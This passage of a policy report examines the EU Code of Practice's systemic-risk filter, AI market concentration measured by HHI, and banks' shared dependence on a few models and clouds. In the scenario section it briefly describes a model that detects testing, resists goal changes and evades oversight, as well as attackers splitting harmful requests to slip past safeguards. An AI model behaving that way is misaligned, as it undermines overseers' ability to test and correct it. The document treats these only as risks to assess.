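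A signatory starts by listing the risks its model might pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Appendix 1 of the chapter gives examples, including risks to privacy, non-discrimination, the environment, economic security and democratic processes, and risks from concentration of power. The signatory must also consider past incidents and near misses, information about similar models, and anything relevant that the AI Office or its scientific panel has communicated.

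It then filters the list using the characteristics in Appendix 1. The three "essential characteristics" of a systemic risk come from Article 3(65): the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, affects the EU market and can spread across the value chain. A risk may also have any of six "contributing characteristics": it grows with the model's capabilities, grows with the model's reach, develops quickly, sets off other risks, is hard to reverse, or allows a few people to cause disproportionate harm.

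The Code gives no formula for combining the nine characteristics. It calls three of them essential, so a risk presumably needs all three to count as systemic, however strongly it shows the other six.

For each risk that passes the filter, the Code requires the signatory to write scenarios, run tests and decide whether the risk is acceptable. It requires none of this for other risks. The table compares how the three lists treat some of the main risks.

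| Risk | Uuk and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Warfare | Biological and chemical risks | Always assessed |
| Cyberattacks | Security | Cyberattacks | Always assessed |
| Loss of control | Control | Loss of control | Always assessed |
| Manipulation | Information; democracy | Influence and manipulation | Always assessed |
| Job losses | Economy | Labour market impacts | Assessed if it passes the filter |
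| Discrimination | Discrimination | Outside the 2026 scope | Assessed if it passes the filter |
| Environmental harm | Environment | Outside the 2026 scope | Assessed if it passes the filter |
| Concentration of power | Power | No chapter of its own | Assessed if it passes the filter |

### Applying the filter to cyberattacks and concentration of power

Large-scale cyberattack is on the fixed list, so a signatory must assess it whether or not it passes the filter. It is still a useful example of a risk that clearly passes. Suppose a new model can find unknown flaws in the software that hospitals use and write programs that exploit them.

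The risk from models that can find software vulnerabilities is specific to high-impact capabilities if weaker models can't find them. Recent models are getting better at this. Bengio and colleagues cite a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The risk from a model that only writes convincing scam emails would not be specific to high-impact capabilities, since much older models can write them too.

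The impact on the EU market is easy to show, because an attack could close hospitals in several countries. Showing spread across the value chain takes some interpretation, because the hospitals may never have used the model and so may not belong to its value chain. But the dangerous ability can spread along the chain, because every coding tool that contains the model may offer that ability to its users. On that reading, the risk meets all three conditions. It also has several of the contributing characteristics, since a small group could attack many targets within hours.

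Concentration of power is harder to classify. Appendix 1 names it as an example, so a signatory has to consider it when making its list. If one provider's model ran inside most of the office software that European companies use, and those companies could not easily switch, the impact on the market would be obvious and the dependence would extend down the value chain.

The candidate risk may still be excluded because it is not specific to high-impact capabilities. The provider could argue that its market position comes from money, data centres and distribution deals, and that a mediocre model bundled with the same software would have become just as dominant. Maham and Küspert consider the risk systemic because there are so few developers, but under the Code that fact can be a reason to exclude it, since it concerns the market rather than the model's capabilities.

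One could reasonably reply that the model's capabilities did cause the dependence if customers chose it because no other model could do the work. This argument is stronger if the model also helps its owner build the next one and stay ahead, and Appendix 1 lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. Market evidence on why customers stay with a supplier would help settle which explanation is right.

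Read literally, the third condition could exclude a different form of concentration that is among the most worrying cases. Suppose a company never sells its most capable model, and uses it internally to gain economic or political influence that no competitor or government can match. This clearly depends on advanced capabilities, and the effect on society could be enormous. But no other company builds on the model, so it is unclear how the impact would spread "across the value chain", as the condition requires.

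The provider applies the filter itself, so a dominant company judges whether its own dominance is a systemic risk. The Code provides some protection against a self-serving judgment. Signatories must interpret doubtful points in Appendix 1 in good faith, and they recognise that they should extrapolate current adoption rates when identifying risks. A provider whose market share is rising fast therefore can't consider only its current share. It must also keep track of its key decisions in case the AI Office asks to see them.

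### From sources to scenarios

"Cyber offence" is too broad to test. A signatory has to break it down into specific causes and then describe how those causes could lead to harm. As Gipiškis and colleagues put it, risk sources are "causally upstream of harms". Appendix 1 of the Code groups them as follows:

- Capabilities are what a model can do, such as using software tools, planning over long periods or evading human oversight.
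- Propensities are what a model tends to do, such as inventing facts, discriminating, resisting changes to its goals or colluding with other models.
- Affordances and other sources concern the model's set-up and surroundings, such as its access to tools, the degree of human oversight, the way the provider releases it and the number of people who use it.

A source of systemic risk may be harmless on its own. For example, a model's ability to find software flaws is useful to a hospital's security team, but it becomes dangerous when combined with weak safeguards and anonymous access.

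The signatory must then write "systemic risk scenarios" for each risk it has identified. The Code defines a scenario simply as one in which the risk might materialise, and leaves the number and level of detail to the signatory, as long as they are appropriate. A scenario for the hospital example might look like this:

*Five criminals with ordinary programming skills buy access to the model through an online interface that does not check identities. They divide their plan into small requests, each of which resembles routine maintenance. The model finds an unknown flaw in a scheduling program used by 300 hospitals and writes code to exploit it. The group runs 50 copies of the model at once and locks the hospitals' records overnight.*

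Each sentence combines sources and suggests something to check. Testers can measure whether the model finds unknown flaws in similar programs. They can also test whether its safeguards detect a harmful plan submitted in pieces. Bengio and colleagues report that this trick still sometimes works. The provider can check whether its monitoring would connect the 50 sessions.

The scenario also affects how hard the testers have to try, because the Code requires them to be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the attackers in the scenario. If the scenario involved a well-funded professional team instead of the five amateurs, the testers would need better tools and more skill. A provider that considers only unskilled attackers could therefore run weak tests and still nominally meet this requirement.

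Loss of control can occur without an attacker. For example, a model might be able to tell when someone is testing it (a capability), tend to resist changes to its goals (a propensity) and have access to its developer's internal servers with little supervision (affordances). Changing any one of these sources of risk changes the scenario. Without the server access, the same model might only produce a worrying conversation.

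Slow social harms fit this format less well. A scenario for concentration of power might run for five years and depend on competitors' failures, customers' contracts and government decisions, which testers can't reproduce in a laboratory. A provider can still write such a scenario and study it with market data or interviews, both of which the Code accepts as sources of information, but determining what the model contributed will be much harder.

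### The dispute over the short list

The fixed list caused a political dispute while the Code was still in draft. Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* describes how the third draft, from March 2025, moved discrimination from the compulsory list to an optional one. Seven members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the AI Act protested to the Commission. According to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they objected that assessing various risks to fundamental rights and democracy was suddenly "entirely voluntary".

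The *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) warned that providers could refuse to give downstream companies information about optional risks the providers had not selected. A company building a recruitment tool, for example, might learn whether the underlying model can help make weapons but not how it treats applicants of different ethnic backgrounds.

The drafters had an argument from the wording of the Act, which defines a systemic risk as one specific to the most advanced capabilities. The chairs of the safety chapter regard this requirement as the "core component" of the definition. On that strict reading, discrimination can be excluded, since weaker models discriminate too. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, calls this interpretation narrow because it requires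 a causal link between advanced capabilities and the risk. CDT points out that Recital 110 expressly mentions harmful bias, discrimination and harm to privacy.

The phrase "specific to" in Article 3(65) favours the drafters, but the recital supports the critics because it states that systemic risks increase with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. Discrimination grows mainly with reach. A recital helps to interpret an article but can't override it, so the question remains open until a court decides it.

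The drafters' other main justification is international practice, which Appendix 1 cites when introducing the four specified risks. Recital 110 supports including CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, because it lists them among the concerns that "international approaches" have identified. But the same list also includes bias, discrimination, disinformation and harm to privacy, so international practice helps to explain the inclusion of the four risks but not the omission of discrimination. The narrower 2026 safety report can't explain the omission either, because it appeared seven months after the Code. The edition available to the drafters covered bias and privacy.

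The drafters also had a practical reason, according to *EU's General Purpose AI Code*, a commentary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. They thought the downstream provider should answer for an application that violates human rights, because a model's developer can't know about every use. This works well when the downstream company causes the problem, for example by telling a recruitment tool to prefer applicants without career breaks, but less well when the bias is in the model. Hundreds of recruitment tools could inherit the same bias, and the companies that sell them may be able to detect it but not to retrain the model.

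Some critics objected to risks on the list. In *EU AI Act* (2025), the model-sharing platform Hugging Face complained that the third draft enshrined two of "the most problematic categories of systemic risk" while weakening transparency, to the disadvantage of smaller organisations.

The final Code is a compromise. Discrimination and privacy are still not among the four specified risks, but providers must now look for other risks across five types, one of which is risks to fundamental rights. The definition of harmful manipulation also mentions damage to democratic processes and the exploitation of people based on protected characteristics. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI Code* reports that Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's negotiators, welcomed the Code's provisions on fundamental rights but joined other members in alleging that last-minute changes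 had weakened risk assessment.

An advantage of a fixed list is that providers can't skip the risks on it. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, cites a finding that fewer than half of the companies in one review reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. If companies neglected even these well-known dangers when testing was voluntary, they may not search very hard for discrimination or concentration of power, since finding such a risk would create more work and could embarrass them.

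The AI Office can reduce this problem without changing the Code. Signatories must take into account relevant information from the Office, so it could send them evidence of large-scale discrimination and then examine how they applied the filter. Adding a fifth specified risk would require an update to the Code. The chairs recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, which would put the first in mid-2027.

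## Measuring market concentration

A few suppliers can dominate one part of the AI industry while many compete in another. Competition authorities therefore define a market first and then measure each company's share of sales in it. AI has four main layers: chips, cloud data centres that rent out computing power, models, and applications that use the models.

### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

The standard measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all market shares in percent. For a market with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10%:

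HHI = 40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

A monopoly scores 10,000, and a hundred equal companies score 100. Squaring the market shares gives large companies extra weight, so the largest company here contributes more than half of the total. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score, in this case 3.3.

The US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the merger guidelines it shares with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), classes a market as highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). A market of five equal companies is over that threshold, at 2,000, while a market of six is under it, at 1,667. The agencies raised the threshold to 2,500 in 2010 and returned it to 1,800 in 2023, but some papers on AI still use the higher number.

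Published figures seldom cover every company in a market. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, adds up the squared shares of only the named companies. The resulting index is a minimum, because including any other company would raise it.

### Shares at each layer

Nvidia sells most of the world's AI chips. SentiSense's *Nvidia Dominates AI Chip Markets Amid Rising Demand*, an item from an investors' news feed, reports that most estimates of its share fall between 70% and 86%, and cites a figure of about 81% for 2026 from IDC, a market research firm. Measured by computing power, Nvidia's share is more than 60%, and Google and Amazon make up most of the rest, according to *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026), a summary of data from the research group Epoch AI. Chipmakers mostly don't disclose exact sales, and Epoch AI warns that its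 figures are often very uncertain.

Market concentration also depends on where the buyers are. In China, Nvidia had 55% of the AI accelerator market in 2025 and domestic makers had 41%, according to IDC figures in The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*.

Cloud computing is less concentrated. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) gives shares of 26% for Amazon, 19% for Microsoft and 16% for Google, based on data from Synergy Research Group, another market research firm. Their combined 61% is slightly below the 63% reported a year earlier in *Cloud Market Share Trends* (Synergy Research Group, 2025). But this market includes ordinary work such as hosting websites. For AI computing alone, Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. That implies an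 HHI of at least about 1,000, the value if the five had equal shares.

For models, the two main surveys come from investors in the companies they rank. *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*, from Anthropic investor Menlo Ventures, estimates that Anthropic receives 55% of business spending on access to language models through programming interfaces, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, surveyed 100 executives of large companies and ranked OpenAI first, with about 56% of model spending. The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast* reports that these executives expected shares of 53% for OpenAI and 18% each for Anthropic and Google in 2026. Menlo's survey is more recent, from September 2026, which may explain part of the difference. The surveys rank different companies first, but both imply a highly concentrated market.

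In applications, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex take 70% of the $34 billion that businesses spend on AI coding tools, according to the same Menlo study (reported in Rojas, 2026, *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*). Among consumer chatbots, the firm Graphite estimated that ChatGPT had more than 81% of sessions across six services in September 2026 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions*). Two months earlier, the web analytics company Similarweb had described the same field as splintering (reported in Constantin, 2026, *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads*).

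Businesses are more evenly divided among platforms for building AI agents. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports a survey in which 162 businesses named their main platform. Of these, 33% named OpenAI's, 24% Google's and 11% Anthropic's.

The table applies the HHI formula to these shares, leaving out companies without a published share.

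| Layer | Market | Largest shares | Minimum HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | AI data-centre chips, 2026 | Nvidia 81% | 6,560 |
| Chips | AI accelerators in China, 2025 | Nvidia 55%, Huawei 20% | 3,510 |
| Cloud | All cloud infrastructure, third quarter of 2026 | Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16% | 1,350 |
| Models | Business spending on model access, 2026 (Menlo) | Anthropic 55%, OpenAI 31%, Google 9% | 4,070 |
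| Models | Business spending on models, forecast for 2026 (Andreessen Horowitz) | OpenAI 53%, Anthropic 18%, Google 18% | 3,460 |
| Applications | Business coding tools, 2026 | Claude Code and Codex 70% together | 2,450 |
| Applications | Six consumer chatbots, September 2026 | ChatGPT 81% | 6,560 |
| Applications | Main agent platform, August 2026 | OpenAI 33%, Google 24%, Anthropic 11% | 1,770 |

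Only general cloud computing has an index clearly below 1,800. The index for agent platforms is almost certainly above that, because the remaining 52 businesses would have to be spread over about 40 platforms to keep it below 1,800.

Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, reach a similar ranking by a different method. They used a language model to extract business relationships from more than 13,000 public documents, such as news articles and press releases, and then counted each company's relationships. Computing hardware was the most concentrated layer, with an HHI of 540 on the scale used here, followed by models at 360. These numbers are low because a small contract counts as much as a large one. Cen and colleagues think weighting by revenue would probably raise them.

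The paper concludes that concentration is increasing even as more companies join the industry. The share of relationships held by the top tenth of companies supports this. But the paper also reports a rise in the reciprocal of the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which indicates less concentration and makes the trend less certain.

Estimates for models also disagree about whether concentration is rising. Menlo's estimated market shares for 2025 were 40, 27 and 21%, which give an HHI of 2,770, up 1,300 points in a year. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of the market for running language models, reports a fall from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026. It calls the latest figure "moderately concentrated", which is true only under the old threshold of 2,500. The two sources evidently measure different markets, since the study gives the Chinese developer DeepSeek 13%, while Menlo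 gives all open models together 4% of business spending.

### Why so few companies dominate

The most basic cause of market concentration is the fixed cost of training. If a model costs $1 billion to train, a provider with 100 million customers has to recover $10 from each, while one with 5 million has to recover $200. The smaller provider must charge more, accept losses or train a cheaper model. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) argues that such economies of scale push the market towards natural monopoly, in which one company can serve everyone more cheaply than several could.

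Prices fit this explanation. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* found that a model that cost twice as much to train was priced only about 35% higher on average, and attributes this to providers spreading training costs over more users. Spending on model development is also growing, and 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, a Chinese newspaper's account of the Menlo report, puts it at $102.5 billion a year.

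Chips are another barrier. A new developer usually has to rent them from companies that develop competing models, such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Companies can avoid buying from Nvidia by designing their own chips, but this is mostly an option for the very largest. Epoch AI found that Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025 because of its own chips.

Skilled researchers and training data are scarce too. Data looks like the weaker barrier, since Cen and colleagues found that trade in data is less concentrated than trade in hardware or models. But their method can't measure the data that a provider gathers from its own users, which rivals can't buy.

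Companies that already have customers can distribute AI products more easily. Microsoft can add a model to office software that a business already pays for, and Andreessen Horowitz's survey found that Microsoft dominates AI applications. Customers also become harder for competitors to win over once they have built on a model. Rojas describes a software team that designs its review process, tests and internal tools around one coding assistant, and whose managers would then rather renew the contract than retrain the team.

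Finally, investment connects the layers. A cloud company invests in an AI lab, the lab spends much of the money on the investor's computing power, and the investor gets access to the lab's models. According to press reports collected by Cen and colleagues, Microsoft has invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI and has access to its technology until 2032, although the partnership is no longer exclusive. Nvidia's plans to invest in OpenAI were less clear. In February 2026, one outlet reported a letter of intent for up to $100 billion, which Nvidia's chief executive said was "never a commitment", and another reported a deal of roughly $20 billion.

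When a chipmaker invests in an AI lab that buys its chips, both sides can benefit, because the lab gets scarce chips and the chipmaker gets a large customer. But a competing chipmaker may then need to offer finance as well as a good chip. The money also comes back to the investing chipmaker as sales, so its revenue partly reflects its own spending and can make demand look stronger than it is.

### Evidence of competition

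High market shares are less worrying if customers can leave. The best evidence that they can is the small gap in ability between closed models and open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. A closed provider that raises its prices sharply therefore risks losing every customer who can manage with a model a few months behind.

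Open models account for 19% of usage but, by Menlo's figures, only 4% of business spending. Price explains almost all of the difference. The newspaper's account gives average prices of $0.13 per million tokens for open models and $0.70 for closed ones. At those prices, 19% of usage should produce about 4% of spending. An index based on spending therefore makes the market look more concentrated than one based on usage would.

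American businesses' spending on open models is also concentrated. Moonshot's Kimi models account for 61% of it, and Chinese models together account for 89%. A business that can't use Chinese models, perhaps because of a government contract, has much less choice. Moonshot can't withdraw Kimi K3.1 Pro, because anyone may host a model that is already public, but it could decide not to release the next one.

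Many businesses also buy from more than one lab. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) uses payment data from customers of Ramp, a company that handles business expenses. In October, 44.8% of these businesses paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI, and 56.8% paid for any AI. So at least 28.6% paid both, which is about half of the businesses that bought AI. Paying for two services makes a customer less dependent on either, though it doesn't make it easy to move a product from one to the other.

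Kharazian reports that the average price per million tokens fell by 21% in one month. The blog post *The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026) cites estimates that the price of any fixed level of ability falls about tenfold a year. Falling prices are limited evidence of competition, since a monopolist whose costs fell tenfold would usually cut its prices too. Profit margins on the newest models would be more informative. The leading labs' most capable models still accounted for 69.5% of the spending in Kharazian's data.

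Market leaders do change. Google's share in Menlo's figures fell from 21% to 9% in a year, and the share of Ramp's customers paying SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, rose by 2.2 percentage points in October to 6.3%. Kharazian expects SpaceXAI to put pressure on OpenAI's and Anthropic's prices, but he also says it has an "immense compute advantage". Its success shows that a newcomer with a great deal of computing power can enter the market, but is little evidence that one without it could.

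### Values, terms and access

Concentration can be a concern even when prices are low, because a provider also decides what its model refuses to do, how it answers political questions, who may use it and when an old version is withdrawn. For example, a supplier might update its model so that it no longer discusses dangerous drug doses. A company that uses the model in pharmacy software can switch if an equally good one is available, but if no other model is good enough, it has to redesign its product around the supplier's decision, as does every competitor that uses the same model.

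When a few providers dominate a market, customers have fewer sets of rules to choose from, and a mistaken rule affects more people. A private company's policy can then have nearly the effect of a law, without a vote or a right of appeal. Customers' reliance on the same provider also makes simultaneous failures more likely, even when that provider treats them well.

Governments, like other customers, depend on suppliers. Cen and colleagues ranked organisations by whether they mostly supply others or depend on them. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC was the leading supplier, while US federal agencies and the US military were among the most dependent. An agency that relies on a provider for its daily work may find it harder to regulate that provider strictly.

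Market share can miss some forms of power. A company that keeps its best model for its own use has no sales of it, so the model adds nothing to the index. Yet the Code lists concentration of power among the risks for signatories to consider.

### Remedies

Merger review is the most established remedy. US authorities presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the market's HHI by more than 100 points to a level above 1,800, but the companies can rebut this. The increase equals twice the product of the merging companies' market shares. In the four-company example, a merger of the companies with 20% and 10% would add 2 × 20 × 10 = 400 points and bring the index to 3,400.

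The FTC and the Department of Justice have kept these guidelines under the Trump administration, according to the law firm Vedder's note *FTC and DOJ Affirm Commitment to Biden Era Merger Guidelines*. An FTC lawyer said in January 2026 that the guidelines were helping the agency assess AI deals (Brown, 2026, *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals*).

Most of the concentration in AI, however, arose without mergers between competitors. The 1,300-point rise in Menlo's figures reflects customers' choices, which merger review doesn't cover. The HHI also captures little of the effect of deals between companies at different layers. If a cloud company with no models of its own bought a lab, the index would stay the same in both markets, even though competing labs might then depend on their rival's owner for computing power.

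Partnerships are even harder to review, because the investor may gain influence without taking control. In January 2025 the FTC's staff published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. It described terms that gave the cloud companies rights to consultation or revenue and committed the labs to spend much of the investment on the investors' cloud services. The staff warned that these terms could make it harder for the labs to switch cloud providers and could limit other developers' access to computing power. In March 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided that it couldn't review the Microsoft partnership as a merger, because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not gained control.

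The EU's Digital Markets Act applies even without a merger. It sets rules in advance for "gatekeepers", very large companies that businesses depend on to reach their customers. For example, gatekeepers may not favour their own products in search rankings. The law normally presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets a financial threshold and one of its listed services has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. The listed services include search engines, virtual assistants and cloud computing, but there is no separate category for general-purpose models.

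In November 2025 the European Commission began investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should count as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act even though they did not meet the usual thresholds. It could also treat ChatGPT as a search engine, as it has under the Digital Services Act, but this would take a separate decision. Either step would cover models only through the services that offer them. A lab that sells model access to other businesses could stay outside the Digital Markets Act if it has no large service of a type the Act lists.

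Interoperability rules aim to make it easier to switch suppliers. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud companies to help customers move to a competitor and phases out the fees for doing so. Similar rules for models could require standard formats for connecting tools and exporting an agent's instructions and stored data. They would probably help most with agent platforms, where customers build more around one supplier. In Marshall's survey, 69% of the businesses that used OpenAI's platform had made it their main one. But a common format can't make two models behave alike, so a careful customer would still have to repeat its tests on the new model.

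Public computing addresses the shortage of chips directly. In 2025 the EU announced a €20 billion fund for up to five "AI gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips that companies and researchers could share. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's AI computing power is equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips. Five gigafactories would add 2.5% to that total if their chips were as fast as an H100, and more if they were faster. That could support several serious developers, but only if the operators gave them large blocks of computing time instead of dividing it into small grants.

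### Could safety duties protect the largest companies?

Critics object that heavy safety duties could worsen market concentration. Evaluations, security and reporting are partly fixed costs, like training. If they cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it on compliance, while one with $100 million spends 20%. Large companies can also afford to influence the rules. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* lists strategic lobbying among the ways established companies might keep out new ones.

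The usual reply is that the heaviest duties apply only to developers of very large models. For a company at California's revenue threshold of $500 million, the same $20 million would be 4% of its revenue. The AI Act's systemic-risk class has no revenue threshold, so it can include a small company, although that company will usually have paid for a very large training run.

The timing also suggests that safety rules are not the main cause of concentration. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* finds that the market was most concentrated in early 2023, more than two years before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply. Removing those duties would not lower the cost of training or ease the shortage of chips. Some of the duties may even help competition, because good documentation makes it easier for downstream providers to compare models.

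The objection is stronger if the EU leaves its compute threshold unchanged, because the Code's safety chapter may eventually cover many more providers than its drafters expected. A small developer with a model well behind the frontier could face costs meant for OpenAI or Google. Raising the threshold would help, as would shared testing facilities that spread the fixed cost of evaluations over many developers. An exemption based on size alone would be riskier, since a small company can also release a dangerous model.

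## Finding dependence on the same few models and platforms

Finding dangerous dependence requires tracing which activities rely on which model and working out how quickly each could switch to something else. A supplier's market share does not show what would stop working if that supplier failed. For example, a bank might spend most of its AI budget on a coding assistant that its programmers could do without for a week, and very little on a model that screens every payment.

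### Mapping dependence

The Financial Stability Board (2025), an international body of finance ministries, central banks and supervisors, studied financial firms' reliance on a few AI suppliers in terms of criticality, concentration and substitutability. Any organisation can use these three ideas to map its own dependence. It first lists its critical functions and how long it could manage without each one. It then traces each function through the software vendor to the underlying model and the cloud that runs it. Finally, it estimates how long a switch would take, including testing a replacement.

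The table does this for an invented bank.

| Function | Vendor | Model | Cloud | Longest tolerable gap | Time to switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment screening | A | X | 1 | 2 hours | 3 weeks |
| Fraud alerts | B | X | 2 | 4 hours | 1 day |
| Customer emails | C | Y | 1 | 1 day | 4 hours |
| Writing code | D | X | 2 | 1 week | 1 day |

The bank buys from four vendors, but three of the products use model X. If the provider withdrew that model, the programmers could wait, but payment screening and fraud alerts would be down for much longer than the bank can tolerate. An outage at cloud 1 would stop payment screening and customer emails, even though they use different models. A supervisor who had such tables from every bank could check whether the same model or cloud keeps appearing in the rows where switching takes too long.

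The model column is probably the hardest to fill in. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) points out that a financial firm may depend on a model developer while its contract is with another software supplier.

Customer lists are only a starting point for finding dependence. Anthropic says that the ten largest banks in the Fortune 500 are its customers, according to PYMNTS's *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic's Claude to Work* (2026), but that doesn't show which of their functions would stop without Anthropic. The report that Barclays processes about 120,000 client emails a day with Claude is more useful.

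Going back to human staff can also become harder over time. The financial technology company FIS and Amalgamated Bank expect their Claude-based agent to cut the time for a money-laundering investigation by about 98%, for example from 50 hours to one. If a bank reduced its staff to match, the remaining investigators could handle only about a fiftieth of the cases by hand when the agent failed.

### Common-mode failure

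The table compares four arrangements of ten hypothetical institutions, each with a 1% chance of failing on a given day. In the second, a tenth of each institution's risk comes from a component that all ten share, and the rest is independent.

| Arrangement | Expected failures | Chance that at least one fails | Chance that all ten fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten independent models | 0.1 | 9.6% | 10^-20 |
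| A tenth of the risk is shared | 0.1 | 8.7% | 0.1% |
| Two models, five institutions on each | 0.1 | 2% | 0.01% |
| One shared model | 0.1 | 1% | 1% |

As in the earlier example of a hundred banks, sharing doesn't change the expected number of failures. When all ten institutions share one model, days with a failure are rarer, but on those days no healthy institution is left to take over the work. The second row is probably the most realistic. With only a tenth of the risk in common, all ten fail together 10^17 times as often as they would if they were independent.

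Ordinary incident statistics can hide dependence on the same few providers. Solutions Magazine's *Of the 3,383 incidents recorded in 2025, cybersecurity accounted for only 10%* reports an average of 282 major incidents a month at regulated financial firms, most with little or no effect on clients. That average alone doesn't show whether there were 282 unrelated faults or one outage that 282 firms reported. Supervisors also need to know when the incidents happened and what caused them.

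Institutions that use AI can fail together in three main ways:

- A service stops, because of an outage or because the supplier withdraws it.
- One model's flaw or bias appears in every product built on that model.
- Similar models respond to the same event in the same way, even though none of them is faulty.

*Financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*, a summary from the Bank for International Settlements, likewise treats reliance on a few providers separately from the "market correlations" that similar models and training data can cause. A map of suppliers is most useful for finding exposure to outages. It can also show which products share a model, but not whether different models make the same mistakes.

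### Outages and lost access

On 20 October 2026, a power failure hit one of Google Cloud's London zones, a group of data-centre facilities. The Associated Press' *Google Cloud outage hits UK banks* (2026) reports that the failure began at 6:08 a.m. GMT and disrupted online services at some UK banks. Inside IT's *Grossausfall bei Google Cloud* (2026) reports that it also affected people in Switzerland, mainly bank customers.

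The services that failed included databases and tools for running applications, according to InternetUA's *Збій Google Cloud у Європі порушив роботу банківських застосунків і сервісів* (2026). Complaints also rose about Revolut, Lloyds Bank, the property site Rightmove and the delivery company DPD, though complaints alone don't prove that Google's outage was the cause. Google advised customers to move their work to another zone or region if they could. A customer that had stored only a copy of its data elsewhere would still have needed a system ready to run there.

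Several outages in 2025 affected AI services. In June, ChatGPT and OpenAI's programming interface failed for hours after a routine operating-system update disconnected many of the company's servers from the network. In October, a fault in the system that directs traffic to an Amazon cloud database disrupted many services, including Lloyds Bank and the AI search engine Perplexity.

In November 2025, Cloudflare, which carries and protects much of the web's traffic, distributed a configuration file that was too large for its own software, and many people could not reach ChatGPT or Claude. These chatbots use different models from competing companies, so a business that kept one as a backup for the other could have lost access to both. A map of dependencies that covered only models and cloud providers would have missed their shared reliance on Cloudflare.

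A supplier can also cut off access deliberately. In June 2025 Anthropic ended most of the direct access that Windsurf, a maker of coding tools, had to its Claude 3 models, amid reports that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf. Windsurf said it had less than five days' notice and had to look for capacity elsewhere. The models still worked, so an estimate of their reliability would not have predicted the loss of access.

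Financial law offers limited protection against such decisions. ActuIA's *AI & Banks* examines Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, and finds nothing in the EU's financial resilience law that guarantees Europeans access to another company's offensive AI tool. A European bank may therefore have to defend against attacks that use a model it can't use to test its own systems.

### One flaw in many products

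Researchers call it "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with formalising the idea in 2021. They showed that even when a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice for each decision-maker, it can leave society worse off than less accurate but independent judgements would.

Suppose two firms are hiring from the same applicants, and each can use either a shared algorithm or its own recruiters, who are slightly less accurate. Either firm does better by switching to the algorithm. But if both firms use it and it underrates the best applicant, both miss that person. Two separate teams of recruiters are less likely to make the same mistake.

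*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) warned that a widely adopted model could repeatedly reject or misclassify the same people, but did not consider this inevitable. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) tested the idea by comparing the share of people whom every system fails with the share expected if the systems failed independently. If three employers each reject half of all applicants, independent decisions would leave 12.5% with no offer. If 25% have none, the ratio of observed to expected is two.

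Bommasani and colleagues found that systems trained on the same data tended to fail the same people. Their results for systems built on the same foundation model were mixed and depended heavily on how the developers adapted it. If a supplier map shows that several products use the same model, that is a reason to test whether they make the same errors, but it doesn't prove that they do.

Different models can share errors too. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared how 349 models answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and how 71 models answered 14,042 questions from another, Helm. For each pair of models, they looked only at questions both got wrong, because two good models will agree on many right answers. Each Helm question had three wrong options, so models that chose among them at random would agree a third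 of the time. They agreed 60% of the time. On the other leaderboard, they agreed 42% of the time, against about 13% by chance.

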